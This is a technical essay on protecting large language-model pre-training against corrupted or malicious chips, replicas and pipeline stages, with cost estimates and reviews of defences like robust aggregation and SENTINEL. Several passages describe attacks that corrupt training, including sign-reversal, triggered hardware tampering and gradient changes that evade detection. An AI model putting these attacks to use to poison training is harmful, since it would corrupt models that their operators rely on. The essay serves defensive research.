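In Llama 3's main layout, each chip holds the same 3.16 billion parameters as 127 others, and the gradient for those parameters takes up 12.7 gigabytes. The first pass around the ring, called a reduce-scatter, splits that gradient into 128 pieces of 24.7 million entries, or 99 megabytes each.

A robust rule can use the same pieces:

1. Each chip cuts its gradient into 128 pieces.
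2. It sends one piece to each of its 127 counterparts and keeps the last one.
3. Each chip now has all 128 versions of one piece, and applies the robust rule to them.
4. It updates the matching parameters and sends them to its counterparts, as in ordinary training.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2021) builds on this pattern, which is known as butterfly all-reduce. Each chip sends 127 messages of 99 megabytes, as it does in the ring, but in the ring the messages are partial sums.

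| | Ring reduce-scatter | Exchange for a robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data each chip sends | 12.6 GB | 12.6 GB |
| Data each chip receives | 12.6 GB | 12.6 GB |
| Received data it must hold at once | 0.1 GB or less | Up to 12.7 GB |
| Extra data for Krum's distances | None | 33 KB |

*AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second. At 50 gigabytes per second, either exchange takes a quarter of a second, or about 4% of a step if the chips do nothing else while they wait.

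Krum compares whole gradients, but each chip holds only one piece of each. The squared distance between two gradients is the sum of the squared distances between their pieces. Each chip therefore calculates the 8,128 squared distances between the 128 versions of its own piece, and an ordinary all-reduce over all 16,384 chips sums them. Every chip then has the same distances and selects the same replica. Centred clipping and the geometric median require even less communication, only 128 numbers per pass.

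### Finding room for 128 versions

Holding 12.7 gigabytes of other replicas' gradients would use 16% of an H100's memory. The median and trimmed mean can work with much less memory because they handle each gradient entry separately. A chip could exchange and combine gradients one layer at a time, which takes about 1.6 gigabytes with eight layers per chip.

Krum can't discard anything until it has the distances for the whole gradient. If the chip already stores the full gradient for its parameters, it can write each incoming piece over the one it has just sent, so it needs little extra memory. Otherwise the replicas could send everything twice, once to measure distances and again to combine the selected gradients. A corrupted replica could then send a harmless gradient first and a harmful one second, so the chips would have to check that the two match.

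Storing worker momentum on the server makes the problem worse. Gupta and colleagues report that the server in their method stores 2(n + 1)d numbers. For 128 replicas of Llama 3 405B, that is 418 terabytes, or 25.5 gigabytes per chip if spread over the whole cluster. This is nearly a third of each chip's memory.

### What the network can no longer do

Some network switches can add up gradients as they pass through, so each chip receives only its 99 megabytes of the summed gradient instead of 12.6 gigabytes. However, these switches can't run Krum if addition is the only operation they support.

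Sums could still help to find a median, though. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) finds it by counting how many values lie at or below a test value, and a count is a sum. Each count halves the range that could contain the median. In the seven-worker example, the search starts with the range from 0 to 10. Five of the seven values are at or below 5, five are at or below 2.5, and four are at or below 1.25. Four is a majority, so the median is at most 1.25. None is at or below 0.625, so the median is higher than that.

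Sixteen rounds would narrow the range to 1/65,536 of its starting width. A count of up to 128 fits in one byte, so the total traffic would be about eight times that of summing the gradients once. Touat and colleagues use the method for private training among as many as a million participants who don't trust one another, and they add cryptography that a company training on its own data doesn't need.

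Clusters also save traffic by summing gradients inside a server before sending them out. A robust rule would not lose this saving in Llama 3's main layout, because the eight chips in a server hold different parameters. Without tensor parallelism, several chips in a server may hold the same parameters. A robust rule would then need each chip's gradient separately, or would have to treat the whole server as one worker.

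The direct exchange adds the most traffic between buildings. Suppose an operator spreads 128 replicas evenly over four buildings. A ring can pass through the buildings one after another, so each building sends out about one gradient's worth of partial sums per step. In the direct exchange, each of a building's 32 replicas sends three-quarters of its gradient to other buildings, for a total of 24 gradients' worth. The operator could run the rule separately in each building and average the four results, but an attacker could then control one building's result by corrupting only a majority of its 32 replicas.

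Finally, the choice of rule affects how well communication can overlap with computation. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, and the system sends those while it is still working on earlier layers. Avraham and colleagues note that operators go to considerable trouble to hide communication this way. Coordinate-wise rules still allow this. With Krum, the system can send the pieces early, but no chip can update any parameters until it has the last distances. Running Krum separately on each layer would remove the wait, but that is a different rule, which might take each layer's gradient from a different replica.

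A robust rule is still possible inside one building. The median appears to have the lowest overhead, but it is also the rule under which the model never learns rare tokens.

### Who runs the rule

In the exchange above, one chip combines all 128 versions of each piece. If that chip is corrupt, it can return arbitrary values for the piece's 24.7 million parameters, and the robust rule doesn't prevent this. A corrupt chip can do more damage in ordinary training, where it can corrupt all 3.16 billion parameters that it shares with its counterparts in a ring.

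Most of the literature, including the work of Lee and colleagues, assumes that the aggregator is honest. Damaskinos and colleagues also trust their server, but suggest that several machines could run the rule and that workers could accept the result on which two-thirds of those machines agree. An exact vote works here because honest aggregators with the same inputs return the same output. Three copies of the aggregator are enough to outvote one bad chip, but each chip would have to send about 38 gigabytes per step instead of 12.6.

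Damaskinos and colleagues also found that a robust rule was useless in unmodified TensorFlow, because any worker could run code on any other machine and overwrite the model's parameters. They had to patch TensorFlow to prevent this. GPU clusters need similar care, since their network hardware can write directly into another machine's memory.

Aggregation could also run on hardware from a different supplier. Each server's CPUs, often from another manufacturer, could run the rule if the GPUs copied the gradient pieces to them at every step.

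### Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol

Gorbunov and colleagues trust no machine at all. They designed their protocol for volunteers who train a model together over the internet, with fewer than half of them corrupt. Each volunteer, or peer, has the whole model and access to all the training data. One step works like this:

1. A public random number determines which examples each peer has to process, so anyone can recompute anyone else's gradient.
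2. Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into n pieces and publishes a hash of each piece. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.)
3. The peers swap pieces and check them against the hashes.
4. Each peer combines the n versions of its piece with centred clipping, which it repeats until the result stops changing. It publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
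5. The peers draw a new random number together. Each publishes the hash of a secret number, and they reveal the secrets only when all the hashes are in, so nobody can adjust their own number to suit the others.
6. The peers use the draw to test the results of step 4.
7. The draw also picks a few validators. Each skips its next gradient and recomputes another peer's instead.

The test in step 6 relies on a property of centred clipping. Once the result has settled, the workers' clipped differences from it add up to zero. With the seven values from earlier and a clipping limit of 0.5, the settled result is 1.2125:

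| Value | Clipped difference from 1.2125 | Clipped difference from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.95 | −0.2625 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | −0.2125 | −0.5 |
| 1.1 | −0.1125 | −0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.0875 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Sum** | **0** | **−1.5** |

If the aggregating peer claims the result is 2, the differences add up to −1.5, so every peer can detect that something is wrong. Each peer knows its own value and the claimed result, so it can compute its difference without seeing the other peers' gradients.

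Publishing every difference in full would take too much data when a piece has millions of entries, so each peer publishes a single number, the component of its difference along a random direction that comes from the draw in step 5. The aggregator has already committed to its result by then, so it can't choose an error that this direction would miss. With n peers, the test adds on the order of n² numbers to the traffic, or 16,384 for 128 peers, regardless of the model's size.

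An accomplice could publish a false number to make the sum zero, but a validator that recomputes the accomplice's gradient will detect it. When a validator accuses a peer, all the others recompute the disputed gradient too, and they ban the accused peer if it cheated and the validator if it didn't. Some offences, such as a message that never arrives, are visible to only one peer. That peer can have the offender removed, but must leave as well. Honest peers never accuse one another, so each such removal takes out at least one corrupted peer and at most one honest peer.

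Unlike rules such as Krum and the median, the protocol uses information from earlier steps, because banned peers stay banned. Corrupted peers can attack only for a limited time before validators catch them, so in the long run training converges about as fast as it would without them.

In a cluster, each peer would be a whole replica. Two validators out of 128 replicas would use 1.6% of the computing power and check each replica about once every 64 steps, or every six or seven minutes. A replica that returns corrupted gradients at every step would soon be caught. One with a defect that appears in one step out of 10,000 would go undetected for 640,000 steps on average, about half of Llama 3's training run. The checks also require healthy chips to reproduce a gradient bit for bit, which takes some effort in production clusters.

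### Measured slowdowns

Gorbunov and colleagues pre-trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on 16 cloud machines with one GPU each. A step took 28.56 seconds, mostly because of the network. Timed separately, centred clipping took 0.04 to 0.09 seconds on a GPU and 0.4 to 0.9 seconds on a CPU, which is about 3% of a step at worst. However, in their breakdown of the same step, aggregation took 4.60 seconds, or 16%, which is hard to reconcile with the separate timing. Neither figure includes the validators' work, which occupied one of the 16 machines.

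The 19% and 43% slowdowns that Damaskinos and colleagues measured in 2019 are mostly of historical interest. They trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters on 19 workers and one server, all without GPUs, and compared the time needed to reach half of the final accuracy. Their software was already 7% slower than standard TensorFlow when it used plain averaging. The workers sat idle while the server aggregated the gradients alone, so aggregation made up 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum and 52% with Bulyan.

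Both rules scaled better with ResNet-50, a larger model whose gradients take much longer to compute. Frontier models are far larger still, their gradients take even longer to compute, and thousands of chips would share the aggregation. I therefore expect network congestion and lost overlap between communication and computation to slow training more than the aggregation arithmetic does, but nobody seems to have published a measurement from a large GPU cluster.

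### The largest models so far

Gorbunov and colleagues' largest test used 64 machines, 31 of them malicious. The other peers banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its original curve after about 150 steps. That is impressive with nearly half the machines corrupt, but the attacks were crude, such as sending the gradient with its sign reversed. The researchers left *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation out of the language-model tests because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step. In the image-classification tests, *A Little Is Enough* was the only attack that required a second validator among 16 peers.

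*Byzantine-Robust Muon* reports using simulated workers to train a slightly larger language model, with 38 million parameters, on short children's stories. This appears to be the largest language model anyone has pre-trained with a robust rule, and it is about one ten-thousandth the size of Llama 3 405B.

Researchers have fine-tuned larger models under attack. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) fine-tunes models with 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters to classify text, running the whole experiment on one workstation. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model among parties who don't trust one another. It uses a blockchain-based trust layer and financial incentives, and reports a 68% reduction in the success rate of attacks. Fine-tuning is an easier test than pre-training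 because the model already works and the run is short.

Much larger pre-training runs have accepted updates from strangers over the internet, but they choose whose updates to use and average those instead of applying a rule like Krum or the median. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, which pays participants according to the quality of their updates and was used to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

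*Covenant-72B* (2026) used Gauntlet for a 72-billion-parameter model. A validator picks the contributors in each round, and the system scales their updates using the median length. The scaling limits the effect of a huge update but doesn't correct the direction of a normal-sized one. The run had at most 20 replicas, which exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the run's optimizer, SparseLoCo.

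Infrequent exchanges would keep the overhead of a robust rule low. But SparseLoCo compresses each update by sending only a small share of its entries, and different replicas often send different entries. A coordinate-wise median of 20 such updates would probably be zero almost everywhere.

In their Pluralis-8B run, Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributors' machines. The run averaged model weights instead of gradients. Only the operator's machines did the averaging, mainly for reliability, because a contributor who left halfway through would have spoiled the result for everyone. The operator also verified each contributor's software before their machine joined, and machines shut themselves down if they detected invalid values in their gradients. A GPU that silently returned slightly wrong numbers would have passed both checks, and its errors would have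 gone straight into the average.

| Pre-training run | Parameters | Participants | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbunov and colleagues | 18 million | 64 machines, 31 malicious | Centred clipping and random checks |
| *Byzantine-Robust Muon* | 38 million | Simulated | Robust rule on worker momentum |
| *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* | 1.2 billion | Open to anyone | Payment according to quality |
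| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' machines | Admission checks, then plain averaging |
| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion | At most 20 replicas | Selection of contributors, scaling by median length |

### Gradient clipping, AdamW and Muon

Most of the proofs assume that the system only multiplies the rule's output by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters, but real training runs include other steps.

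Operators usually clip the averaged gradient, but a threshold that suits the average is too low for a single replica's gradient. At the noise levels that Aach and colleagues measured, one replica's gradient is two to three times as long as the average of 128. Clipping each replica's gradient before combining them therefore requires a higher threshold, or it will shorten every honest gradient. Krum's output also needs a higher threshold, because it is a single replica's gradient. Gorbunov and colleagues used clipping to train ALBERT-large, but their proofs for the clipped version of their method cover only convex losses.

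AdamW causes a more basic mismatch. The usual guarantees limit the total length of the error, but AdamW rescales each entry separately, so even entries with tiny gradients get full-sized steps. Suppose the honest gradient is 1 in one entry and −0.001 in another, and corruption adds 0.01 to both at every step. The total error is small and the first entry hardly changes, but the second becomes 0.009, so AdamW takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction for that entry. The coordinate-wise rules should do better here because they keep each entry within the range of its own honest values.

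Muon does something similar to whole matrices. It rescales the momentum for a weight matrix so that all its independent directions are about equally strong. This prevents a huge gradient from causing a huge step, but it also gives a weak direction full of errors as much weight as a strong one. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* therefore measures an error by the sum of its strengths in all directions (the nuclear norm). This sum can exceed the error's ordinary length (the Frobenius norm) by a factor of up to the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension, which is 128 for a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, like some of those in Llama 3 405B.

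In the experiments, the 38-million-parameter model predicted text better when trained under attack with Muon than with either of two simpler optimizers. Muon also beat a tuned version of AdamW in a separate comparison. The proof still holds when Muon's equalising step is approximate, if the error stays within a set limit, but nothing guarantees that the five rounds of approximation used in the experiments meet that limit.

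## Tensor parallelism and how one bad chip spoils a whole replica

A robust aggregation rule compares finished gradients, one from each replica. In Llama 3's main layout, 128 chips compute each gradient together and exchange partial results that no other chip computes. Robust rules can't check these partial results, and an error in one usually reaches the whole replica's gradient.

### One layer on two chips

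A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a non-linear function to each value, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. In tensor parallelism, each chip computes some of the intermediate values and multiplies them by the matching rows of the second matrix. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) calls the results partial sums, which the chips add together to get the block's output.

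Suppose the intermediate values are 1, 2, 3 and 1, and the weights for one output are 1, 1, 1 and 2. Chip A handles the first two values and chip B the last two:

chip A: 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

chip B: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5

The output is 8. If chip B wrongly returns 50, the output is 53.

Replacing the sum with a median doesn't help. The median of two numbers is their average, so doubling it gives 53 again. With more chips, the median gives the wrong total even when all of them are healthy. Suppose eight chips correctly compute 3, 5, −2, 0, 20, 1, −4 and 6, so the output should be 29. Their median is 2, and eight times that is 16. Krum with f = 1 returns 3, and eight times that is 24. Both rules treat the 20 as an outlier, although it is correct and makes up more than two-thirds of the output.

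Robust rules rely on honest values lying around a common centre, but partial sums have none because each is a different part of a total. The system cannot determine from chip A's 3 that chip B should have returned 5. It would have to repeat chip B's multiplication or test it with a checksum.

### From one partial sum to every gradient

When the chips in a tensor-parallel group combine their results, a wrong value from one chip reaches all the others. Ma and colleagues therefore compared their faulty and healthy nodes just before this step.

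Suppose the next layer multiplies the output by 0.5 to make a prediction, the correct answer is 5, and the loss is half the squared error.

| | All chips healthy | Chip B returns 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the split layer | 8 | 53 |
| Prediction | 4 | 26.5 |
| Prediction minus correct answer | −1 | 21.5 |
| Gradient for the next layer's weight | −8 | 1,139.5 |
| Gradients for chip A's weights | −0.5, −1 | 10.75, 21.5 |
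| Gradients for chip B's weights | −1.5, −0.5 | 32.25, 10.75 |

Chip A did all its arithmetic correctly, but its gradients have the wrong sign and are 21.5 times too large.

The same thing happens across a full model. Later layers compute with the wrong output, and attention carries the error to later tokens in the same sequence. The backward pass then starts from wrong predictions, so even the layers before the fault get wrong gradients. All 128 chips end up with errors in their slices. A robust rule sees one bad worker, although only one chip in 128 is at fault. (A one-time error affects only one of the 16 sequences that a replica processes per step. A lasting defect can affect them all.)

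Real models limit the size of the error better than this example does. Before each block, a transformer divides a token's vector by its root mean square, the typical size of its entries. In Llama 3 405B that vector has 16,384 entries. If one of them is 10,000 times too large, the root mean square rises about 78-fold, so the division shrinks every other entry to 1/78 of its correct size. The block then receives an input of normal size that consists almost entirely of the error.

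The backward pass has no such limit. In the fault-injection runs by Altenbernd and colleagues, the gradient norm normally stayed around 2. Only faults in the backward pass raised it, to between 100 and 10¹⁹ and sometimes to infinity.

Accidental errors mostly shrink before they reach the gradient. On Node 9 in Ma and colleagues' study, wrong values in the backward pass were off by an average factor of about 10¹³ at the worst moment, but in a separate run the node's gradient was never off by more than 1.7%. Ma and colleagues split each model over the chips of one node with tensor parallelism, so their gradient measurements already include errors that spread from chip to chip. A spoiled replica, in which at least one chip corrupts the gradient, may therefore have only a small gradient error. A deliberately altered chip could cause a much larger one.

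An error in the gradient for a chip's own weights spoils only one slice out of 128, because no other chip in the replica uses the result. The median and trimmed mean compare that slice with its 127 counterparts without affecting the other slices, so they can tolerate many more such chips. Krum accepts or rejects the whole replica, even when only one slice is bad.

### The share of spoiled replicas

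Let p be the share of chips that corrupt their results at a given step, and k the number of chips per replica. If bad chips are scattered at random, each chip is healthy with probability 1 − p, and all k are healthy with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected share of spoiled replicas is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is small, this is close to kp. The table applies the formula to both Llama 3 layouts and to a larger cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each.

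| | Llama 3, main phase | Llama 3, long sequences | Meta's 98,304-GPU test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per replica | 128 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Replicas | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| Spoiled if p = 0.01% | 1.3% | 19% | 56% |
| Spoiled if p = 0.1% | 12% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Spoiled if p = 0.5% | 47% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Spoiled if p = 1% | 72% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Value of p that spoils half | 0.54% | 0.034% | 0.0085% |
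| Bad chips at that value | About 88 | About 6 | About 8 |
| Fewest chips that can spoil half | 64 | 4 | 6 |

No robust rule works once half the workers are corrupted. In Llama 3's main phase, corrupting 0.54% of the chips at random is enough to reach that limit on average. An attacker choosing which chips to corrupt would need only 64 of the 16,384, one in each of 64 replicas. If the operator had set the trimmed mean to tolerate 12 corrupted replicas (f = 12), 13 corrupted chips in different replicas would exceed that limit.

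The long-sequence phase is far more fragile, although the hardware is the same. If nobody removed faulty GPUs, 13 would probably accumulate during a 13-week run. If they were scattered at random, they would be in about 12 of the 128 replicas in the main layout, but in six or seven of the 8 replicas in the long-sequence layout. Most of these GPUs give correct results at most steps, so far fewer replicas would be wrong at any one time, but an attacker's trigger could activate every altered chip at once.

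The figures for the 98,304-GPU cluster may be too pessimistic. Each of Meta's large replicas also used data parallelism internally, so a robust rule could compare smaller groups if the system kept their gradients separate. Salpekar and colleagues don't give the size of those groups. They chose 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise. With smaller replicas, a GPU crash would remove less computing power, but every replica needs a lot of memory to hold a full set of weights and optimizer states.

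### When bad chips sit together

The formula assumes that bad chips are independent of one another. If they come in groups of c within the same replica, the share of spoiled replicas falls to about

1 − (1 − p)^(k/c)

Suppose every bad server contains eight bad chips. With 1% of chips bad, the share of spoiled replicas in Llama 3's main layout drops from 72% to 15%, and the share of bad chips needed to spoil half the replicas rises from 0.54% to 4.2%. In the long-sequence layout, that second share rises to only 0.27%.

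There is little evidence on whether bad chips cluster like this. In a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent data corruption to seven servers, but a single bad GPU in each server would be enough to produce that pattern.

Tampering with a shipment would be more likely to produce clusters of bad chips, but the number of replicas they spoil depends on where the operator installs them. Suppose an attacker alters a delivery of 512 chips for a 16,384-GPU cluster. If the operator keeps the delivery together, it fills four replicas, which most robust rules could handle. If the operator scatters the chips at random, they spoil about 126 of the 128 replicas.

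Network design affects this too. Llama 3's layout fills one replica before starting the next, so 16 neighbouring servers usually form one replica. At ByteDance, Jiang and colleagues prioritized keeping chips with the same slice of the model close together, which shortens the path for gradient traffic. In such a layout, 16 neighbouring altered servers could belong to 16 different replicas. An operator using a robust rule against tampering would do better to build each replica from as few deliveries as possible, even if gradients had to travel further.

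### Weights and optimizer states that only one chip holds

Even a perfect aggregation rule can't protect the steps that come after aggregation. The optimizer stores extra numbers for every parameter, which take 8 bytes per parameter in Foreman's 32-bit example. For Llama 3 405B, that would be 3.2 terabytes, or 25 gigabytes per chip if every replica kept its own copy. Llama 3's training divided the optimizer states among the replicas, which cut the figure to 0.2 gigabytes per chip. Each chip therefore held the only copy of the optimizer state for roughly 25 million parameters, which it updated for all 128 replicas.

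If a chip computes its parameter update incorrectly, every replica receives the same wrong parameters. The replicas then compute correct gradients for a damaged model. These gradients agree with one another as closely as before, so a robust aggregation rule can't detect the error.

Errors in the stored numbers can last a long time. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Xia and colleagues show that flipping exponent bit j of a number from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 2^(2^j), so flipping bit 5 makes it about 4 billion times larger. Such a flip in the running average would make the parameter almost stop moving. With the decay rate of 0.999 that Altenbernd and colleagues used, the average would take about 22,000 steps to return to normal. If the running average instead became zero, the next step could be about 32 times too large.

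A wrong parameter can also be slow to recover. Later gradients will often push it back, but AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. Llama 3 405B's learning rate peaked at 0.00008, so undoing an error of 1 would take at least about 12,000 steps.

Salpekar and colleagues report a possible case of this. In a 2-trillion-parameter model, 32 consecutive parameters in one layer jumped by more than 10 million. They found the faulty server by working out which machine held that part of the model. They don't say which calculation failed. A bad gradient seems unlikely to be the cause if the run used AdamW or a similar optimizer, because one step could not have moved a parameter that far.

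Memory faults can also corrupt stored states, though ByteDance's two studies differ on how much this matters. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of the corruption they investigated because error-correcting codes protect it. Lei and colleagues, however, found a GPU whose memory flipped single bits without triggering that protection.

Keeping several copies of the weights and optimizer states would solve much of the problem. In Meta's 12-replica system, every replica has its own copy and applies the same summed gradient, so healthy copies should match exactly if the software performs the updates in the same way. A majority vote over short checksums can then identify a damaged copy. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that such checksums miss errors in the forward and backward passes, because averaging spreads those errors equally to every replica. Robust aggregation and checksums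 of the stored state therefore cover different parts of a training step.

Copies help only if the system compares them. Meta's system saves the weights and optimizer states from one replica in each checkpoint, and a replica that restarts after a failure copies them from one other replica. If the source replica's copy is damaged, the damage spreads to the checkpoint or the restarted replica. Extra copies also need space. Salpekar and colleagues move optimizer states to the server's ordinary memory and take about 60 milliseconds to fetch each gigabyte back. Fetching 25 gigabytes at that speed would take 1.5 seconds, which would add a delay equal to a quarter of a Llama 3 step unless the transfer overlapped with other work. Three copies of each slice would need only 0.6 gigabytes per chip and would be enough to outvote one bad chip.

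### The "same quantity" test

A simple test shows where comparing chips can work: do several of them compute the same quantity, or independent estimates of it?

| What the system divides | Do several chips compute the same quantity? |
|---|---|
| Text among replicas (data parallelism) | Yes, apart from sampling noise |
| One layer's matrices (tensor parallelism) | No |
| Groups of layers (pipeline parallelism) | No |
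| Experts (expert parallelism) | Not within a replica |
| One long sequence (context parallelism) | Only for weight gradients |
| Optimizer states, one copy | No |
| Optimizer states, a copy in each replica | Yes, exactly |

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between data and pipeline parallelism. Robust aggregation suits replicas that send gradients for the same parameters, but not pipeline stages that pass layer outputs to each other.

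Expert parallelism is for models that contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so within a replica nobody can check one expert's output against another's. Copies of the same expert in different replicas estimate the same gradient, but these estimates can be noisy because an expert sees only some of each replica's tokens. If few replicas send any tokens to an expert, the median may erase its update, as it does for rare tokens.

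The step that assigns tokens to experts can also fail. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that made an error while recording these assignments. The program later crashed because the resulting groups of tokens had the wrong sizes. An error that kept the sizes consistent would have sent tokens to the wrong expert without causing that crash.

Context parallelism, which Llama 3 used for long sequences, gives each chip a different part of the text but the same weights. In that phase, each slice of the model was on 16 chips in each of the 8 replicas, or 128 chips in total. If an error affected only one chip's weight gradient, the system could therefore compare that gradient with 127 others, as in the main phase, provided it kept them all separate.

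That comparison doesn't work for errors in the attention keys and values, which each chip computes for its own tokens and then shares with the other 15. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that, to balance the load, Meta cut each sequence into 32 chunks and gave every chip one from the first half and the matching one from the second half. Because tokens attend to earlier parts of the text, a wrong key in any chip's early chunk can affect the late chunks on all the others, and all 16 chips may return corrupted gradients together.

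Comparing each chip with its counterparts in other replicas, instead of with its neighbours, can also reveal errors inside a replica. Xia and colleagues measure how much each block changes the typical size of the numbers that pass through it. The replicas process different text, so their exact outputs differ, but they use the same weights, so the change in size should be similar. The system compares each replica's figure with the median of the others and raises an alarm if the gap is unusual for that layer. This can locate the source of an error before the error reaches the gradient. The comparison misses errors in the queries and keys, because these errors barely change the size of the output, so the system computes the queries and keys twice.

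## Pipeline parallelism and corrupted messages between stages

In pipeline parallelism, each stage needs the output of the one before it, so a corrupted message between two stages also corrupts the results of stages that are working correctly. The error may first become visible several stages away from the fault. Robust aggregation rules do not cover these messages, just as they do not cover the partial sums in tensor parallelism.

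### What the stages send each other

In Llama 3's main layout, each stage of a replica is one server with eight chips. In the forward pass, the server sends its activations to the next stage, at 16,384 numbers per token, or 268 megabytes for a sequence of 8,192 tokens at two bytes per number. In the backward pass, it receives a message of the same size containing activation gradients, which measure how fast the loss would change with each activation. The server uses them to calculate gradients for its own parameters and activation gradients for the previous stage. Each replica has 15 boundaries between stages and processes 16 sequences per step, so it sends at least 480 such messages per step.

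How far an error spreads depends on the message's direction. Wrong activations from stage 4 of 16 affect every stage, as a wrong partial sum does, but wrong activation gradients from stage 4 affect only stages 1 to 3. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that activations are orders of magnitude larger than their gradients, so an attacker can make larger changes to activations.

Errors can also grow as they pass through later stages. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a stage's output is off by at least 10%. If a faulty stage 2 introduces a 4% error and each later stage increases it by half, the error is 6% after stage 3, 9% after stage 4 and 13.5% after stage 5. The monitor then flags stage 5, even though its arithmetic was correct.

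### The first attacks

The first published attack on pipeline stages came from Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They fine-tuned models with between about 350 million and 7 billion parameters, splitting each over six machines, and let one machine in the middle cheat. In the forward attack, it reversed the sign of its activations. In the backward attack, it sent random noise instead of activation gradients. The attack rate, apparently the probability of tampering, was 0.3 or 0.7. The table gives the resulting perplexity for two of the models, where lower is better:

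| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 0.3 | Forward, 0.7 | Backward, 0.3 | Backward, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, WikiText | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, OpenWebText | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At the higher rate, every attack harmed the model, and most ruined it. At the lower rate, 7 of the 12 attacked models performed better than the unattacked ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had trained for too long and overfitted, which would make them a poor baseline for judging mild corruption.

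Lu and colleagues had only one pipeline, so they had no duplicate stages whose outputs they could compare. To detect tampering, they gave each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers and had it repeat that stage's computation. They argue that this detects every tampered message, but it roughly doubles the arithmetic. A mismatch also shows only that one of two neighbouring stages is at fault, so the system skips both for that step. A frontier cluster has many copies of every stage, which allows a check that requires less computation.

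### How SENTINEL works

SENTINEL is a system from Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet on other people's machines. It places trusted computers, called verifiers, between the stages, and every message passes through one. For each boundary, the verifier keeps a running average of past messages:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · hₜ

Here hₜ is the average of the messages that passed the check at step t, taken over all copies of the stage. In the main tests, β was 0.9 for activations, so their average covered roughly the last ten steps, and 0.8 for activation gradients, so theirs covered roughly the last five. The messages all come from different text, so the average describes only what a message at that boundary usually looks like.

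The verifier measures the difference between each new message and the average in four ways:

- the mean absolute difference between their entries;
- the squared distance between them after rescaling both to the same mean and spread, which picks up changes in pattern;
- the share of entries with opposite signs;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both onto random directions and measures how far the values of one would have to move to match the other.

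Each measure has its own threshold, which the verifier sets from the differences it recorded over the past 100 steps. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the quartiles of those differences, it flags a message whose difference Γ satisfies

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁)

With quartiles of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k = 1.5, the test flags anything below 0.7 or above 1.3. The verifier keeps adjusting k to hold false alarms near a chosen rate. The test also flags messages that are too close to the average, which is a sensible precaution against attacks like *A Little Is Enough*, whose corrupted gradients contain suspiciously little noise.

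SENTINEL bans a worker after five violations, but removes one violation from the worker's record after 100 clean steps. It bans a worker immediately if a message from that worker exceeds the threshold by a factor of 100.

To avoid blaming honest stages, the verifiers work through the pipeline in order. When one of them flags a message, it tells the later verifiers that this batch is tainted. They stop using the batch to update their averages and don't count its anomalies against the workers. The batch still continues through the pipeline, so the culprit notices nothing. On the way back, the verifiers replace its activation gradients with the running average. (In a data centre, the operator could simply leave that replica out of the step, which would lose one part in 128 of the batch.)

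This protection depends on catching the first bad message. In a version of SENTINEL for networks that send each batch to whichever worker is free, an undetected attacker can corrupt the averages that all the verifiers keep for its stage. The verifiers might then accuse every honest worker at that stage. With fixed pipelines, as in a data centre, the damage should stay within one replica.

### What SENTINEL caught and missed

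The main experiments trained a Llama-style model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. It had 16 stages with eight copies each, or 128 workers. Two of the eight workers at each monitored stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at the same time. Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of banned workers that were malicious) with recall (the share of malicious workers that the system banned). Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. The table shows some of the results:

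| Corruption | F1 | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: noise with a normal mean and spread | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Activations: 100 steps out of date | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activation gradients: random values | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Activation gradients: noise with a normal mean and spread | 88% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
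| Activation gradients: all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Activation gradients: 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

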